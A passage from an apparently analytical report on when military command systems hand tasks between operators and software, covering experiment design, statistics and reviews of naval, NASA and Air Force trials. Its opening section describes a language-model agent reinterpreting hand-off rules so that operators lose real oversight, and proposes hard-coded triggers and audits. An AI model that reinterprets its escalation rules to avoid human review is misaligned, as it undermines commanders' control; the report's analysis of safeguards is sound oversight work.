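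Older systems prompt the operator for input at programmed points, such as when confidence falls below a limit. An agent can choose a different action. In Davidovic's example, the agent has a record that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time, so it may accept a lower confidence or send another sensor to look, without going back to the operator. Davidovic adds that even if programmers write explicit rules for when to prompt the operator, the language model may still interpret them.

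The task allocation table may still require the agent to "ask when identity is uncertain", but the agent now decides what counts as uncertain, and therefore what triggers a hand-off. Its memory can change that decision from one watch to the next. Two identical aircraft could then lead to different hand-offs, and a crew could not rehearse for either.

Davidovic considers the objection that a person still makes the final decision to strike, and replies by comparing that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the charge. On the example ship, the commander's explicit yes would have the same weakness if an agent had chosen which readings to pass on.

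Davidovic also rejects the objection that people can supervise the agent, because it makes too many decisions for anyone to follow in real time and supervising it would itself require AI. This argument is convincing for a network that combines thousands of sensors, but less so for an operator with ten tracks who can open the original readings for any of them. How much human judgement remains therefore depends on the amount of data and on whether the crew has time to check the agent's summary against the original readings.

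The argument is partly about future systems. Davidovic found no public evidence that a language-model agent is at the core of Lattice, the defence company Anduril's system for combining sensor data and directing equipment. But the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management, and the department's innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that directs autonomous vehicles from plain-language orders.

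Davidovic thinks a ban would be unrealistic and recommends safeguards that include keeping some parts of the control software outside the language model's interpretation. Hand-off triggers are good candidates for this because ordinary code can check a track's range and alert the operator at 40 miles, regardless of what the agent concludes.

The code must also use information that the agent cannot change. The example ship's range trigger fires only if a track has no identity. If an agent enters a weakly supported label at 41 miles, the trigger never fires. The designer could make the trigger count only a label that a person has confirmed or that a separate identification system supports.

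A crew can also check a random sample of the cases that the agent did not refer to them. Suppose the agent handles 200 tracks alone and mislabels five. Checking 20 gives a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking 80 raises the chance to about 92 per cent. At a minute per track, checking 80 would take 80 minutes, so most of the checking would have to happen after the watch.

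## Designing a fair comparison of static and adaptive allocation

The Army aviators' experiment had no static condition. A fair test compares a static and an adaptive allocation that differ only in what starts a hand-off. Any other difference is a confound, meaning that it could also explain the result.

### A static rival worth beating

The first step is to state exactly which static allocation is the baseline. Having the operator do everything by hand is the easiest baseline to set up, but beating it may only show that the software is useful.

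Frame, Boydstun and Lopez (2019) give a US Air Force example in *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*. They simulated a program, the Autonomous Manager, that moves four surveillance tasks between an analyst and software. In each of 10,000 runs, the analyst and the software each had a random average score between 0 and 100 per cent on every task. The analyst alone averaged 50.0 per cent, and the team with the manager averaged 66.3 per cent.

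Frame and colleagues also calculated an "optimal" score of 66.8 for a fixed-owner allocation, in which each task stays with whoever is better at it. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 100 averages 66.7, so the manager's advantage came almost entirely from giving each task to the better performer. A designer with good capability ratings can do that before the mission. The manager came close to that score by trial and error, which would help a designer who has no such ratings.

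In other runs, the abilities of both the analyst and the software changed abruptly. If the change came halfway through, a fixed-owner allocation tuned for the first half would average about 67 per cent before it and 50 after, or 58 overall. The manager would probably have beaten that allocation, since its reported gain over the lone analyst fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points, though both gains are hard to reconcile with the averages above, which differ by 16 points. The report doesn't compare the manager with such an allocation, and a designer needs that comparison.

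The second step is to tune the baseline. On the example ship, the 40-mile rule would be a weak baseline because its first hand-off on the saturated watch comes at minute 14. A rule that hands off tracks whenever more than six are waiting for an identity is also static, and it would act at minute 2. The designer should try several limits for this rule on recorded traffic, put the same effort into tuning the adaptive trigger, then freeze both and test them on new traffic.

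Both conditions also need the same software, displays and permitted levels of automation. Otherwise the adaptive condition may perform better because its aid is more capable.

### Traffic that rises and falls

The load has to rise and fall within each run, at times the operator cannot predict. If it is high throughout every scenario, the best policy may be to leave the automation on, and the allocation that uses more of it will tend to perform better. A good trigger would never activate the automation if the load were always low.

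The number of tracks and the difficulty of the work should also vary separately. A few ambiguous aircraft can overload an operator without triggering a rule based on the number of tracks, while thirty airliners in an air lane can trigger it when the operator is coping well. A test with only a few ambiguous aircraft favours adaptive allocation, and a test in which number and difficulty always rise together favours static allocation.

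Some runs should include automation failures. Bailey and colleagues built these into their flight task, where software normally corrected faulty gauge readings and lit a red warning. In 10 or 35 per cent of cases, depending on the group, the software did neither, and the participant had ten seconds to notice. On the ship, the software could mislabel a few aircraft, making the same errors on the same aircraft in every condition.

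The trigger for a hand-off can fail too. The adaptive system's workload estimate might freeze at a low value for five minutes during a rush, or the static rule might count the same aircraft twice. The comparison should test each system with its own most plausible fault.

Experiments need far more failures than a ship would normally have, because otherwise most participants would never see one. The designer should therefore report normal and failure runs separately and weight them afterwards. Suppose adaptive allocation saves 6 seconds per track on a normal watch and costs 60 seconds per track on a watch with a failure. If *q* is the share of watches with a failure, the average saving is

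6 × (1 − *q*) − 60 × *q*

This is positive only if *q* is below about 9 per cent. An experiment with a failure in half its runs would therefore give the opposite result to the one expected on a ship where one watch in fifty has a failure.

### Participants and order

Participants should come from the group that will use the system. In the Dutch naval runs, warfare officers left more signals waiting than their assistants did, so a study that includes both should divide each role equally among the orders of conditions. Testing with students can reveal an unreadable message or an obviously bad limit, but not how an experienced officer decides which tracks can wait.

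People also improve during a study. Bailey and colleagues' participants practised for 20 minutes first, but their average situation awareness score rose from 50 to 66 to 77 per cent over three runs. If everyone had used a static system first and an adaptive one last, this improvement would have looked like a benefit of adaptive automation.

Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, accepted that risk. Twenty people fought simulated forest fires with what they believed was an automated assistant. They used three versions, always in order of increasing capability, because the researchers feared that participants would behave incoherently if the assistant became less capable between runs. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of better automation from that of practice. Giving each version to a different group would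 have avoided the problem but required more people.

Three conditions have six possible orders, and equal numbers of participants should follow each. Each person also needs different traffic in each condition, because someone who remembers that the fourth aircraft is hostile will identify it faster the second time. The designer rotates the sets of traffic so that each is used equally often in every condition.

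### The same help at someone else's moments

An adaptive system may also do better only because it provides more automation. If the software handles identification for half of an adaptive run and a fifth of a static one, the amount of automation could explain the whole difference. Yoked control deals with this by pairing each adaptive participant with a partner who gets the same automation for the same length of time, but on the adaptive participant's schedule rather than their own.

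Prinzel, Pope and colleagues used this design for NASA in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (2001). Thirty-six students did a joystick tracking task like the Army aviators' while counting high tones among low ones. For 12 of them, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic when an engagement index based on their own brain activity crossed its resting average. Another 12 were their yoked partners. The last 12 got about as many switches, but at random times.

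| Group | When tracking switched | Average tracking error | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | When the participant's own index crossed the average | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | When the partner's index did | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | At random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

Each person did two 16-minute runs, and the table averages them. In one run, the adaptive system automated tracking when engagement was high, as a designer would want, and in the other it was set to do the reverse. When the system automated tracking at high engagement, the adaptive group tracked better and reported less workload than any group did in any other run. The report attributes workload scores of 72.5 and 87.7 in the two runs to the adaptive group, but their average, 80.1, is also the average for all three groups together, so the scores almost certainly describe all 36 people.

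The experiment is good evidence that timing mattered, since the yoked partners had the same switches. It doesn't show that adaptive automation beats a good static schedule, because no group had one. This gap is serious because a simple timer might have done as well as the brain measurements. Prinzel and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which six pilots tracked better when control changed every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60.

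A reviewer should also count this experiment only once, because the dissertation and the NASA report appear to cover the same data. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) describes the same design, number of people and results.

Yoking is harder on a ship because traffic affects everyone's workload. If both partners face the same rush of aircraft, the yoked partner also gets help during the rush, and the comparison tests only whether help should be timed to the individual's workload. If they face different traffic, it tests whether help should be timed to workload at all. The designer has to choose which question to test. The yoked schedule should also specify how many tracks to reassign and for how long, rather than which ones, since the partner may already have identified a particular track.

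Yoked controls can also isolate the burden of choosing when to use automation. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, one group switched on the automation themselves, while their yoked partners received the same help without having to decide.

A yoked condition helps to explain why an adaptive system works, but a study still needs the tuned static condition to show whether the system is worth buying. In that comparison, the adaptive and static systems should each use whatever amount of automation suits them best.

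### Measures fixed in advance

Before the first participant arrives, the designer should name one main outcome and write down how to calculate it. A study that tests ten independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Time to identify each track; missed, late and wrong decisions | Averaging only identified tracks leaves out the ones nobody reached |
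| Workload | NASA-TLX, ratings during the run, heart or eye measurements | One rating at the end can hide a short overload |
| Situation awareness | SAGAT or SART | Recalling a dial reading is not the same as understanding the situation |
| Trust and reliance | Questionnaires; how often operators accept wrong labels or reject right ones | Less checking can be justified trust or over-reliance |
| Cost of hand-offs | Number per hour, recovery time, reversals | A trigger that never fires has no such costs |

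The main measure should be task outcomes for the operator and the software combined. If an operator identifies ten tracks correctly while the software mislabels five others, the result should include those five errors.

NASA-TLX is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Small mistakes in using it can spoil a comparison. In the questionnaires that Brown and colleagues print, the performance scale runs from good to poor after the first scenario but from poor to good after the other two. Without correction, a participant who thought they had performed equally well in all three scenarios would get different scores.

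Physiological measures add information between questionnaires, but a signal that controls the automation can't also be independent evidence that the automation worked. In the sensible run, Prinzel and colleagues' adaptive group had a higher engagement index under automatic tracking than under manual. This had to happen if the equipment worked, because a high index turned the automation on. The evidence of a benefit comes from the tracking scores and workload ratings.

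In SAGAT, the experimenter stops the simulation, blanks the screens, asks participants what is happening, and scores their answers against the facts. The questions should cover all three levels of situation awareness, for example by asking where track 16 is, whether it is keeping to its lane, and which aircraft will reach the ship first. The stops should be unpredictable. Because they interrupt the work, recovery times are best measured in runs without stops.

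SART is a self-rating after the run. Its usual score is

situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

SART is quicker than SAGAT and doesn't interrupt the task, but operators can't report an aircraft they never noticed. Since demand is part of the SART formula, a system that lowers workload will also raise the score, even if the operator understands no more than before. A study that expects workload to fall should therefore use SAGAT as its main measure of awareness.

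Recovery time is how long the operator takes to make a first correct action on a track after it is returned. A reversal is a hand-off that the operator or the system undoes within a set limit, such as one minute. Both need precise definitions in advance, because changing the limit from one minute to three can change how the same two systems rank.

### Simulation before people

Testing every promising setting on trained operators would take too long, so designers can first use simulations to narrow the choice. Goodman (2016), in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, began with activity diagrams of a tablet game in which the player draws routes that take coloured spaceships to matching planets without collisions. The diagrams show each action as a box, the order of actions as arrows and each performer as a separate lane.

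Goodman's diagrams show that moving "draw a route" from the player's lane to the software's lane creates new work for the player. The player and the software now have to exchange updates on what each is doing, and the player has to keep checking the screen to see whether the software is doing well. On the ship, a hand-off may save an operator 60 seconds of identification but add 5 seconds to read the message and 30 to check the label and catch up. A model that omits these new tasks would put the saving at 60 seconds instead of 25.

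Goodman then turned the diagrams into a model in IMPRINT, a US Army program that simulates work as a sequence of events. The modeller gives each task a range of possible durations and a workload value. IMPRINT runs the sequence repeatedly and adds up the workload values of the tasks the person is doing at each moment.

The model and a later experiment with people both examined how long the software waits before drawing a route. The player becomes a supervisor if the software acts at once, but does the work if it waits too long. The delay significantly affected performance and who did what in both studies. A comparison of triggers should therefore use the same delay in both conditions, or the delay becomes another confound.

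Such a model can reveal missing tasks and impossible workloads, and help identify which delays to test. It can't establish how operators will behave, because the modeller supplies the rules for their behaviour. Goodman also notes that the players weren't military operators and the game wasn't a military system.

Rowan's 2023 experiments suggest that an IMPRINT model should also include the extra workload that follows each hand-off. Otherwise, the simulation will favour triggers that fire too often. The size and duration of this extra workload on a ship would have to come from tests with naval tasks.

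In *Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach*, Rowan (2024) then checked the predictions minute by minute. Forty people did the four-part multitask battery for 20 minutes, with low or high demands and with manual or automatic tracking. Every 60 seconds the experimenter said "workload", and the participants gave theirs as a percentage of their maximum. A fixed schedule triggered the automation.

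Rowan considers the models validated because the ratings followed the same general pattern as the predictions when the two were overlaid. The averages support the direction of each effect but not its relative size.

| Comparison | Predicted difference (IMPRINT units) | Difference in ratings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| High demands minus low demands | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Manual tracking minus automatic | 23.2 | 13.5 |

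IMPRINT's predictions and the ratings use different units, so only the proportions are comparable. IMPRINT predicted that automating the tracking would matter four times as much as the change in demands, but in the ratings it mattered only about 1.3 times as much. A designer who trusted the model would expect too much from the automation. All four groups also seem to have done the low-demand parts first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the difference between low and high demands.

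The Air Force's simulated manager is useful for checking a rule under thousands of conditions. If the team's average score is below a minimum, the manager switches the worst-performing task between the analyst and the software. Otherwise, it acts on the analyst's simulated heart rate, moving the analyst's worst task to the software if the rate is high and the software's worst task to the analyst if it is low. The manager can also restore the previous allocation if that one worked much better.

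These simulated runs can expose a rule that keeps passing tasks back and forth or fails when abilities change. In them, the manager didn't help when the analyst was an expert and the software a novice, since the analyst alone did very slightly better. But the simulation leaves out the main drawbacks of adaptive allocation, because the simulated analyst doesn't need time to catch up after a hand-off and can't lose situation awareness. A good score is therefore enough to justify a trial with people, but not a purchase.

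### A hidden person in place of the software

Designers can also test people's reactions before the software exists by running a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the machine. In Brown and colleagues' study, the "automated assistant" was a member of the research team in another room who received typed requests and sent water trucks to refill fire trucks. The simplest version accepted one refill at a time, the next accepted two, and the third accepted three and could ask permission to continue.

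The team chose this method for three reasons. They didn't have to write advanced software, participants needed less training because the person acting as the machine could work out what they meant, and participants would behave as if they were using a real machine. The last benefit depended on deceiving participants, so the team told them the truth by email afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

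Participants sent about the same number of messages with each version of the feature, but the median number of tasks they handed off rose from 14 to 20.5 because they put more tasks into the messages. Because of a flaw in the display, six of the first ten participants missed a chat message about a second fire, so the experimenter pointed it out to the other ten if necessary. A pilot trial should catch such problems, because changing the procedure halfway splits the study into two smaller ones.

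Having a hidden person play the software can't establish how well the real software will perform, because a person who understands a badly worded request may be a more capable aid than the product. In a comparison of triggers, the hidden person should follow a script, respond after a set delay, and use only the signals that the real system would have. Otherwise, someone who can see an operator struggling will time the help better than any workload estimate could. The same person should also play the software in the static condition, following the same script except for the trigger.

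### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. When each person works under both allocations, the standardised difference is

*d* = average difference between a person's two scores ÷ standard deviation of those differences

If adaptive allocation saves 7 seconds per track on average, and the saving varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, *d* is 0.35. Power is the chance that a study will find a real difference of a given size. For 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed is roughly

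*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² + 2

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The final 2 corrects for estimating the standard deviation from the sample. A *d* of 0.35 gives 64 + 2 = 66 people.

| Standardised difference | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 8 |

A study with eight people, the number in the Dutch naval runs, can reliably detect a standardised difference only if it is somewhat above 1. If the true difference were 0.35, a study of that size would have about a 14 per cent chance of detecting it. The studies that did detect it would also overestimate it, because only an unusually large result is significant in such a small sample.

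Comparing separate groups takes more people than testing the same people in every condition, because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. With 12 people in each group, as in the NASA experiment, a comparison of two groups reliably detects only differences of about 1.2 between-person standard deviations or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations would take about 130 people per group.

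A sample of 66 people suits a study with three conditions because 11 people can complete the conditions in each of the six possible orders. The designer should recruit more, since some data will be unusable. Bailey and colleagues excluded 4 of 40 people from each experiment, and at that rate a study needs 74 recruits to finish with 66.

Few navies can spare 74 trained operators, but more runs per person can partly make up for fewer people. The 20-second standard deviation corresponds to a variance of 400. Suppose 100 of that reflects lasting differences in how much people benefit and 300 is chance variation from run to run. With four runs per condition instead of one, the chance part falls to 75. The standard deviation drops to 13.2 seconds, *d* rises to 0.53, and 30 people are enough. The designer can estimate the two parts from a pilot in which a few operators repeat each condition.

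Sample size also limits what a designer can conclude from a study that finds no difference. If eight people show an average saving of zero with the original 20-second standard deviation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 17-second loss to a 17-second gain per track. With 66 people, it runs from a 5-second loss to a 5-second gain. If the designer decided beforehand that a difference under 7 seconds is too small to matter, the larger study supports choosing the simpler static rule, but the smaller one does not settle the choice.

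## What the comparisons have found

Few published comparisons meet that standard. Most are small, and several compare adaptive allocation with no automation or with a weak static baseline. In others, the allocation described as adaptive uses a fixed trigger. The results of all these studies can still help a designer who checks what each one compared.

### Eight people in a naval command centre

The experiment closest to the example ship tested the Dutch naval design. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reports an "overall efficiency effect of 60%" with eight naval officers, and 65 per cent in "asymmetrical" scenarios. These are presumably the smuggling scenarios in de Greef and Arciszewski's earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment.

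The eight participants spent one day learning the workstation and did the trials the next day. They had to identify nearby ships and aircraft, defend and steer their own ship, and direct a helicopter. The experimenters played the helicopter crew, the coastguard and the rest of the ship's company. The workload was high in all the scenarios.

The abstract of the 2010 paper does not define efficiency, so the 60 per cent figure could mean several things. For an operator who normally handles 60 tracks an hour, at 60 seconds each, a 60 per cent gain in tracks per hour would bring the total to 96. A 60 per cent cut in time per track would leave 24 seconds, which allows 150 tracks an hour. The measure might also include tracks that the software labelled, in which case it would rise with every hand-off even if the operator worked no faster. A navy should find out which measure the figure uses before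 relying on it to decide how many operators a ship needs.

The difference between the two kinds of scenario is probably too small to rely on with only eight people. The figure was 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the asymmetrical scenarios, so it was about 55 per cent in the traditional ones if both kinds counted equally. A higher figure in the asymmetrical scenarios is still plausible, because the smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks and left more work waiting.

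In the non-adaptive runs, operators still got a signal when their picture of a track differed from the software's. The baseline therefore seems to have been a fixed-owner allocation at a level like CONSENT, which is a fairer comparison than fully manual work. But no condition used a fixed trigger, and the load was high in every scenario, so a simple rule that gave the software every aircraft in an air lane from the start might have helped just as much. The experiment is good evidence that a busy operator benefits when software takes some of the tracks, but much weaker evidence that the software should wait for signs of overload before taking them.

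De Greef and Arciszewski report a clear improvement in performance but no difference in workload or trust. Operators seemed to watch a smaller area when the work got harder, which may explain the workload result. De Greef and Arciszewski connect this habit to Veltman and Jansen's theory that operators meet higher demands either by trying harder or by lowering their goals. Lowering goals makes sense on an eight-hour watch, when nobody knows how long a rush will last. An operator who gives up ten tracks may use the time to look at ten others, and would then report the same workload while getting more done.

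That explanation is untested, and a sample of eight could easily have missed a real change in workload. The same caution applies to the 2010 paper's finding that adaptive automation had no negative side effects.

### An aid that starts at a preset time

Unlike the naval experiment, a 2007 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues used a fixed trigger. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* summarises it. Each participant supervised an uninhabited aircraft and an uninhabited ground vehicle on a simulated reconnaissance mission. When the aircraft detected a possible target, the participant zoomed in and chose its type from a list. When the ground vehicle stopped at an obstacle, the participant either planned a new route or told it to carry on. Participants also answered messages and watched for changes to icons on a map.

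The aid was automatic target recognition, which took over the job of identifying targets. There were three conditions, each with easier and harder versions of the message task:

| Condition | When target recognition came on | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Never | Fixed-owner |
| Static | At a preset point in the mission | Fixed-trigger |
| Adaptive | If the participant noticed fewer than 50 per cent of the map changes | Adaptive |

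Before the aid started, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how many map changes people noticed. Afterwards, people noticed more changes with either kind of aid than without one, and more with the adaptive aid than with the static one. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. Both kinds of aid reduced workload compared with manual control, but the summary reports no difference in workload between them.

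This is the most direct evidence here for an adaptive trigger over a fixed one. The trigger and the main outcome were the same measure, but the aid could not raise the score directly, because the software identified targets and participants still had to spot the map changes themselves. Answers to the separate questions about enemy units also support the result.

The result is slightly puzzling, however, because everybody in the static condition got the aid, while in the adaptive condition a participant who noticed 60 per cent of the changes did not. One would expect those participants to do worse than if the aid had relieved them of a task. The adaptive aid may have started earlier for the people who needed it, or stayed on at better times. The summary does not give the timing, the share of people who got the aid, the number of participants or the size of the effects. It also gives no results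 for target identification or route planning, so the adaptive aid could have improved awareness while worsening performance on those tasks.

De Visser and Parasuraman reported similar findings in 2011 for people working with robots. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) reports that participants had a lower workload with an adaptive aid than with a static aid or none. By the end of the session, they also trusted it more than participants with the static aid trusted theirs. Johnson attributes this to the adaptive aid helping only at busy moments. Participants might have trusted an aid with a fixed trigger just as much if the trigger had happened to match those moments.

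### An aid that follows the traffic

In a 1997 experiment, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a computer aid for planning aircraft descents. The aid was on all the time, only in heavy traffic, or only in light traffic. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated a lower workload when the aid was on only in heavy traffic than under either of the other arrangements.

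The comparison with the light-traffic condition shows that timing mattered, because the aid also switched on and off there. More surprisingly, controllers whose aid was always on had a higher workload than those who had it only in heavy traffic, even though they had the same help in heavy traffic and extra help in light traffic. Perhaps they had to monitor the aid even when they did not need it.

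The 2007 summary presents this as evidence for adaptive over static automation. In this report's terms, it is evidence for a fixed trigger over a fixed-owner allocation. The summary does not report how many people took part or how well the controllers handled the aircraft.

The label matters because later papers cite such experiments together. De Greef and Arciszewski cite seven works to show that adaptive automation improves performance, workload, awareness or skill. These include Hilburn's traffic experiment, the experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which control changed at set intervals, and the 1996 monitoring experiment, in which a schedule worked as well as a performance trigger. A reader who counts all seven as evidence against fixed triggers will be too confident in adaptive ones.

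### What the US Air Force has tested

The most recent military trials are also the most closely related to engagement decisions. The US Air Force runs them as a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint, companies and military programmers build software for one part of battle management and try it with operational crews. According to Executive Gov, battle managers first work through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the prototypes.

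The second sprint, in July and August 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. According to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, which an operator would need 25 minutes to look through at five seconds each. So many options help a commander only if something sorts them first, which makes the sorting part of the decision.

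The third sprint, in September 2025, covered courses of action, the sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying the systems could produce them in under a minute. The best machine solutions were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid.

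The difference is large enough that the software probably is faster. The accuracy figures are harder to compare, because they compare the best machines with typical people. One participating officer described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. In the second sprint, one algorithm's recommendations were only 70 per cent valid, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The published accounts don't report how often crews accepted an invalid recommendation, which matters because wrong advice did so much harm in Rovira and colleagues' simulated engagements.

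The trials continued in May 2026 with a larger event, called MASH, that combined several decisions. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported in July that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the data analysis was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a further sprint, dated July 2026 in a U.S. Air Force photo caption. Software measured the crews' runs in real time, both at baseline and with the companies' tools, but the article gives no figures.

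These accounts describe comparisons of crews with and without new software, not of static with adaptive allocation. The division of work appears to be fixed throughout, with the software generating options and people choosing among them. The trials can therefore help a designer fill in the capability ratings for a table, but not choose triggers for adaptive allocation. If crews always do the baseline run first, as in the design that Executive Gov describes, the practice they gain also biases the comparison towards the new tools.

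A future sprint could answer the question with little extra work, because the crews, scenarios and measuring software already exist. The organisers would need one condition in which the tool always produces the options, one in which it starts when a preset number of targets is waiting, and one in which it starts when the crew falls behind.

### A fighter mission with three kinds of help

STAR-SKY, the French-led testbed with US and Canadian partners, comes closer to such a comparison. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues report its pilot study in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter and had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air, avoid missiles and forbidden airspace, and use information from a drone.

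The pilots flew the mission under three conditions. In the "reference" condition, they had no assistance. In the "manual" condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading, which makes this condition adaptable. In the "dynamic" condition, an AI system proposed taking over, and the pilot accepted or refused.

| Average | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance (%) | 64.4 | 81.3 | 88.8 |
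| Missed strikes (%) | 33.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Every measure except time improves at each step, and time improves with the dynamic aid. However, the sample appears to be small. The paper does not state the number of participants, but the averages all fit eight flights per condition, which would mean four people, since each person flew each condition twice. With three strikes per flight, the missed strikes would be 8, 3 and 2 out of 24, so the dynamic condition would have missed only one fewer strike than the autopilot.

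Practice may also have raised scores in the dynamic condition. The six sessions are listed in the order reference, manual, dynamic, repeated once, and the mission scenario stayed the same apart from details such as map coordinates and call signs. Paul and colleagues consider this a way to manage learning effects. Repeating the cycle reduces them, but the dynamic flights still came, on average, one session later than the manual ones and two later than the reference ones. If practice alone added 7.5 points per session, it would explain the whole difference between the manual and dynamic conditions, which is quite possible for people who had only two ten-minute training sessions. Practice would have to add about 12 points per session to explain the whole gap between the reference and dynamic conditions, so some of that gain is more likely to be real.

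The dynamic aid, an AI system, could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the autopilot handled only altitude and heading. This difference alone could explain the shorter flights. The better results might therefore come from a more capable aid, more practice or a well-timed proposal, and the pilot study cannot separate these explanations.

The paper reports no significance tests and no results from the heart and brain sensors that participants wore. It also does not specify what made the system propose a takeover. Paul and colleagues offer the figures as initial benchmark data for a new testbed, which is a reasonable use for them. A full experiment would need to correct these problems and add a condition in which the autopilot engages at fixed points in the mission.

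### An office game with five kinds of partner

A larger experiment avoided the problem of order by giving each group a different partner. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Salikutluk and colleagues had 50 people each play an office game with a simulated robot. Each pair sorted books and filed documents from delivery boxes. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the robot could fetch their labels. One of them also had to answer the doorbell in time, or the pair lost a delivery.

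Ten people worked with each version of the robot, for three rounds of eight minutes. The versions differed in what the robot did when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent. With no autonomy, it did nothing. At low autonomy it asked what to do, at moderate autonomy it suggested an action, and at high autonomy it acted and then informed the person. The last version moved between these levels. For example, it brought the person a label if it was confident about which one they needed, and asked if it was not.

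This last version is adaptive in a broad sense. Its rules used an estimate of what the person could see and was doing, but not of their workload or performance. Much of what changed was the approval of an action rather than who held the task.

| Robot's autonomy | Average team score (standard deviation) | Commands from the person | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 (34.6) | 30 | 2.1 |
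| Low | 197.4 (30.9) | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203.3 (30.6) | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 210.9 (36.8) | 16 | 2.6 |
| Changes with the situation | 220.0 (36.0) | 17.5 | 3.6 |

According to the abstract, teams performed best with the robot that changed its autonomy. That robot did have the highest average score, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. A book or a completed folder earned five points, so the adaptive robot's lead over the high-autonomy robot was worth less than two books. With ten people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points or more, twice the gap between the best and worst robots. Changing autonomy may therefore have a useful benefit that the experiment was too small to detect, but the results don't establish one.

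The clearest difference was in accepted deliveries. Teams accepted significantly more of them with the high-autonomy and changing robots than with the other three, and there was no significant difference between those two. Participants said they wanted the robot always to answer the door so that they could stop thinking about it. A simple fixed-owner allocation would meet that request.

The low-autonomy robot asked 2,181 questions in 30 rounds, or about one every seven seconds, and people responded to 27 per cent of them, which is a warning about systems that ask before acting. People accepted 66 per cent of suggestions from the moderate robot and 42 per cent from the changing one. They particularly disliked suggestions about their own work. One person was irritated when the robot asked them to answer the door when they were already on the way. Some messages went unanswered because participants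 had to move from the keyboard to the mouse to reply, and some participants reported missing messages because they were concentrating on their own tasks. An operator in a command centre may have both problems.

Salikutluk and colleagues think the game was not demanding enough to reveal large effects. People could give orders to a passive robot and still score well. They could also recover easily when the robot brought a label of the wrong colour, usually by changing their own plan to use it. Mislabelling an aircraft can have much worse consequences, so a system that becomes more cautious when it is unsure might be more useful on a ship than in this game.

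### Thirty-five studies pooled

Since most single experiments are too small to settle the matter, pooling them is an obvious next step. Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in which people did a task with and without adaptive automation. She expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which apart from a small-sample correction is

*g* = (average with adaptive automation − average without) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

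with the sign set so that a positive number always means an improvement.

| Outcome | Pooled *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation has about a 60 per cent chance of outperforming a randomly chosen person without it, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The "safety" figure is based mainly on indirect measures, such as situation awareness scores and responses to simulated failures, because accidents are rare in laboratory studies.

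These averages don't show whether adaptive allocation is better than static allocation, because the comparison condition could be either static automation or manual work. Suppose half the studies compared adaptive allocation with manual work and found a benefit of 0.6, while the other half compared it with static automation and found 0.1. The average would be 0.35, just as it would if the benefit were 0.35 against both. A designer who already has decent static automation would gain very little by switching to adaptive allocation in the first case, and a worthwhile amount in the second.

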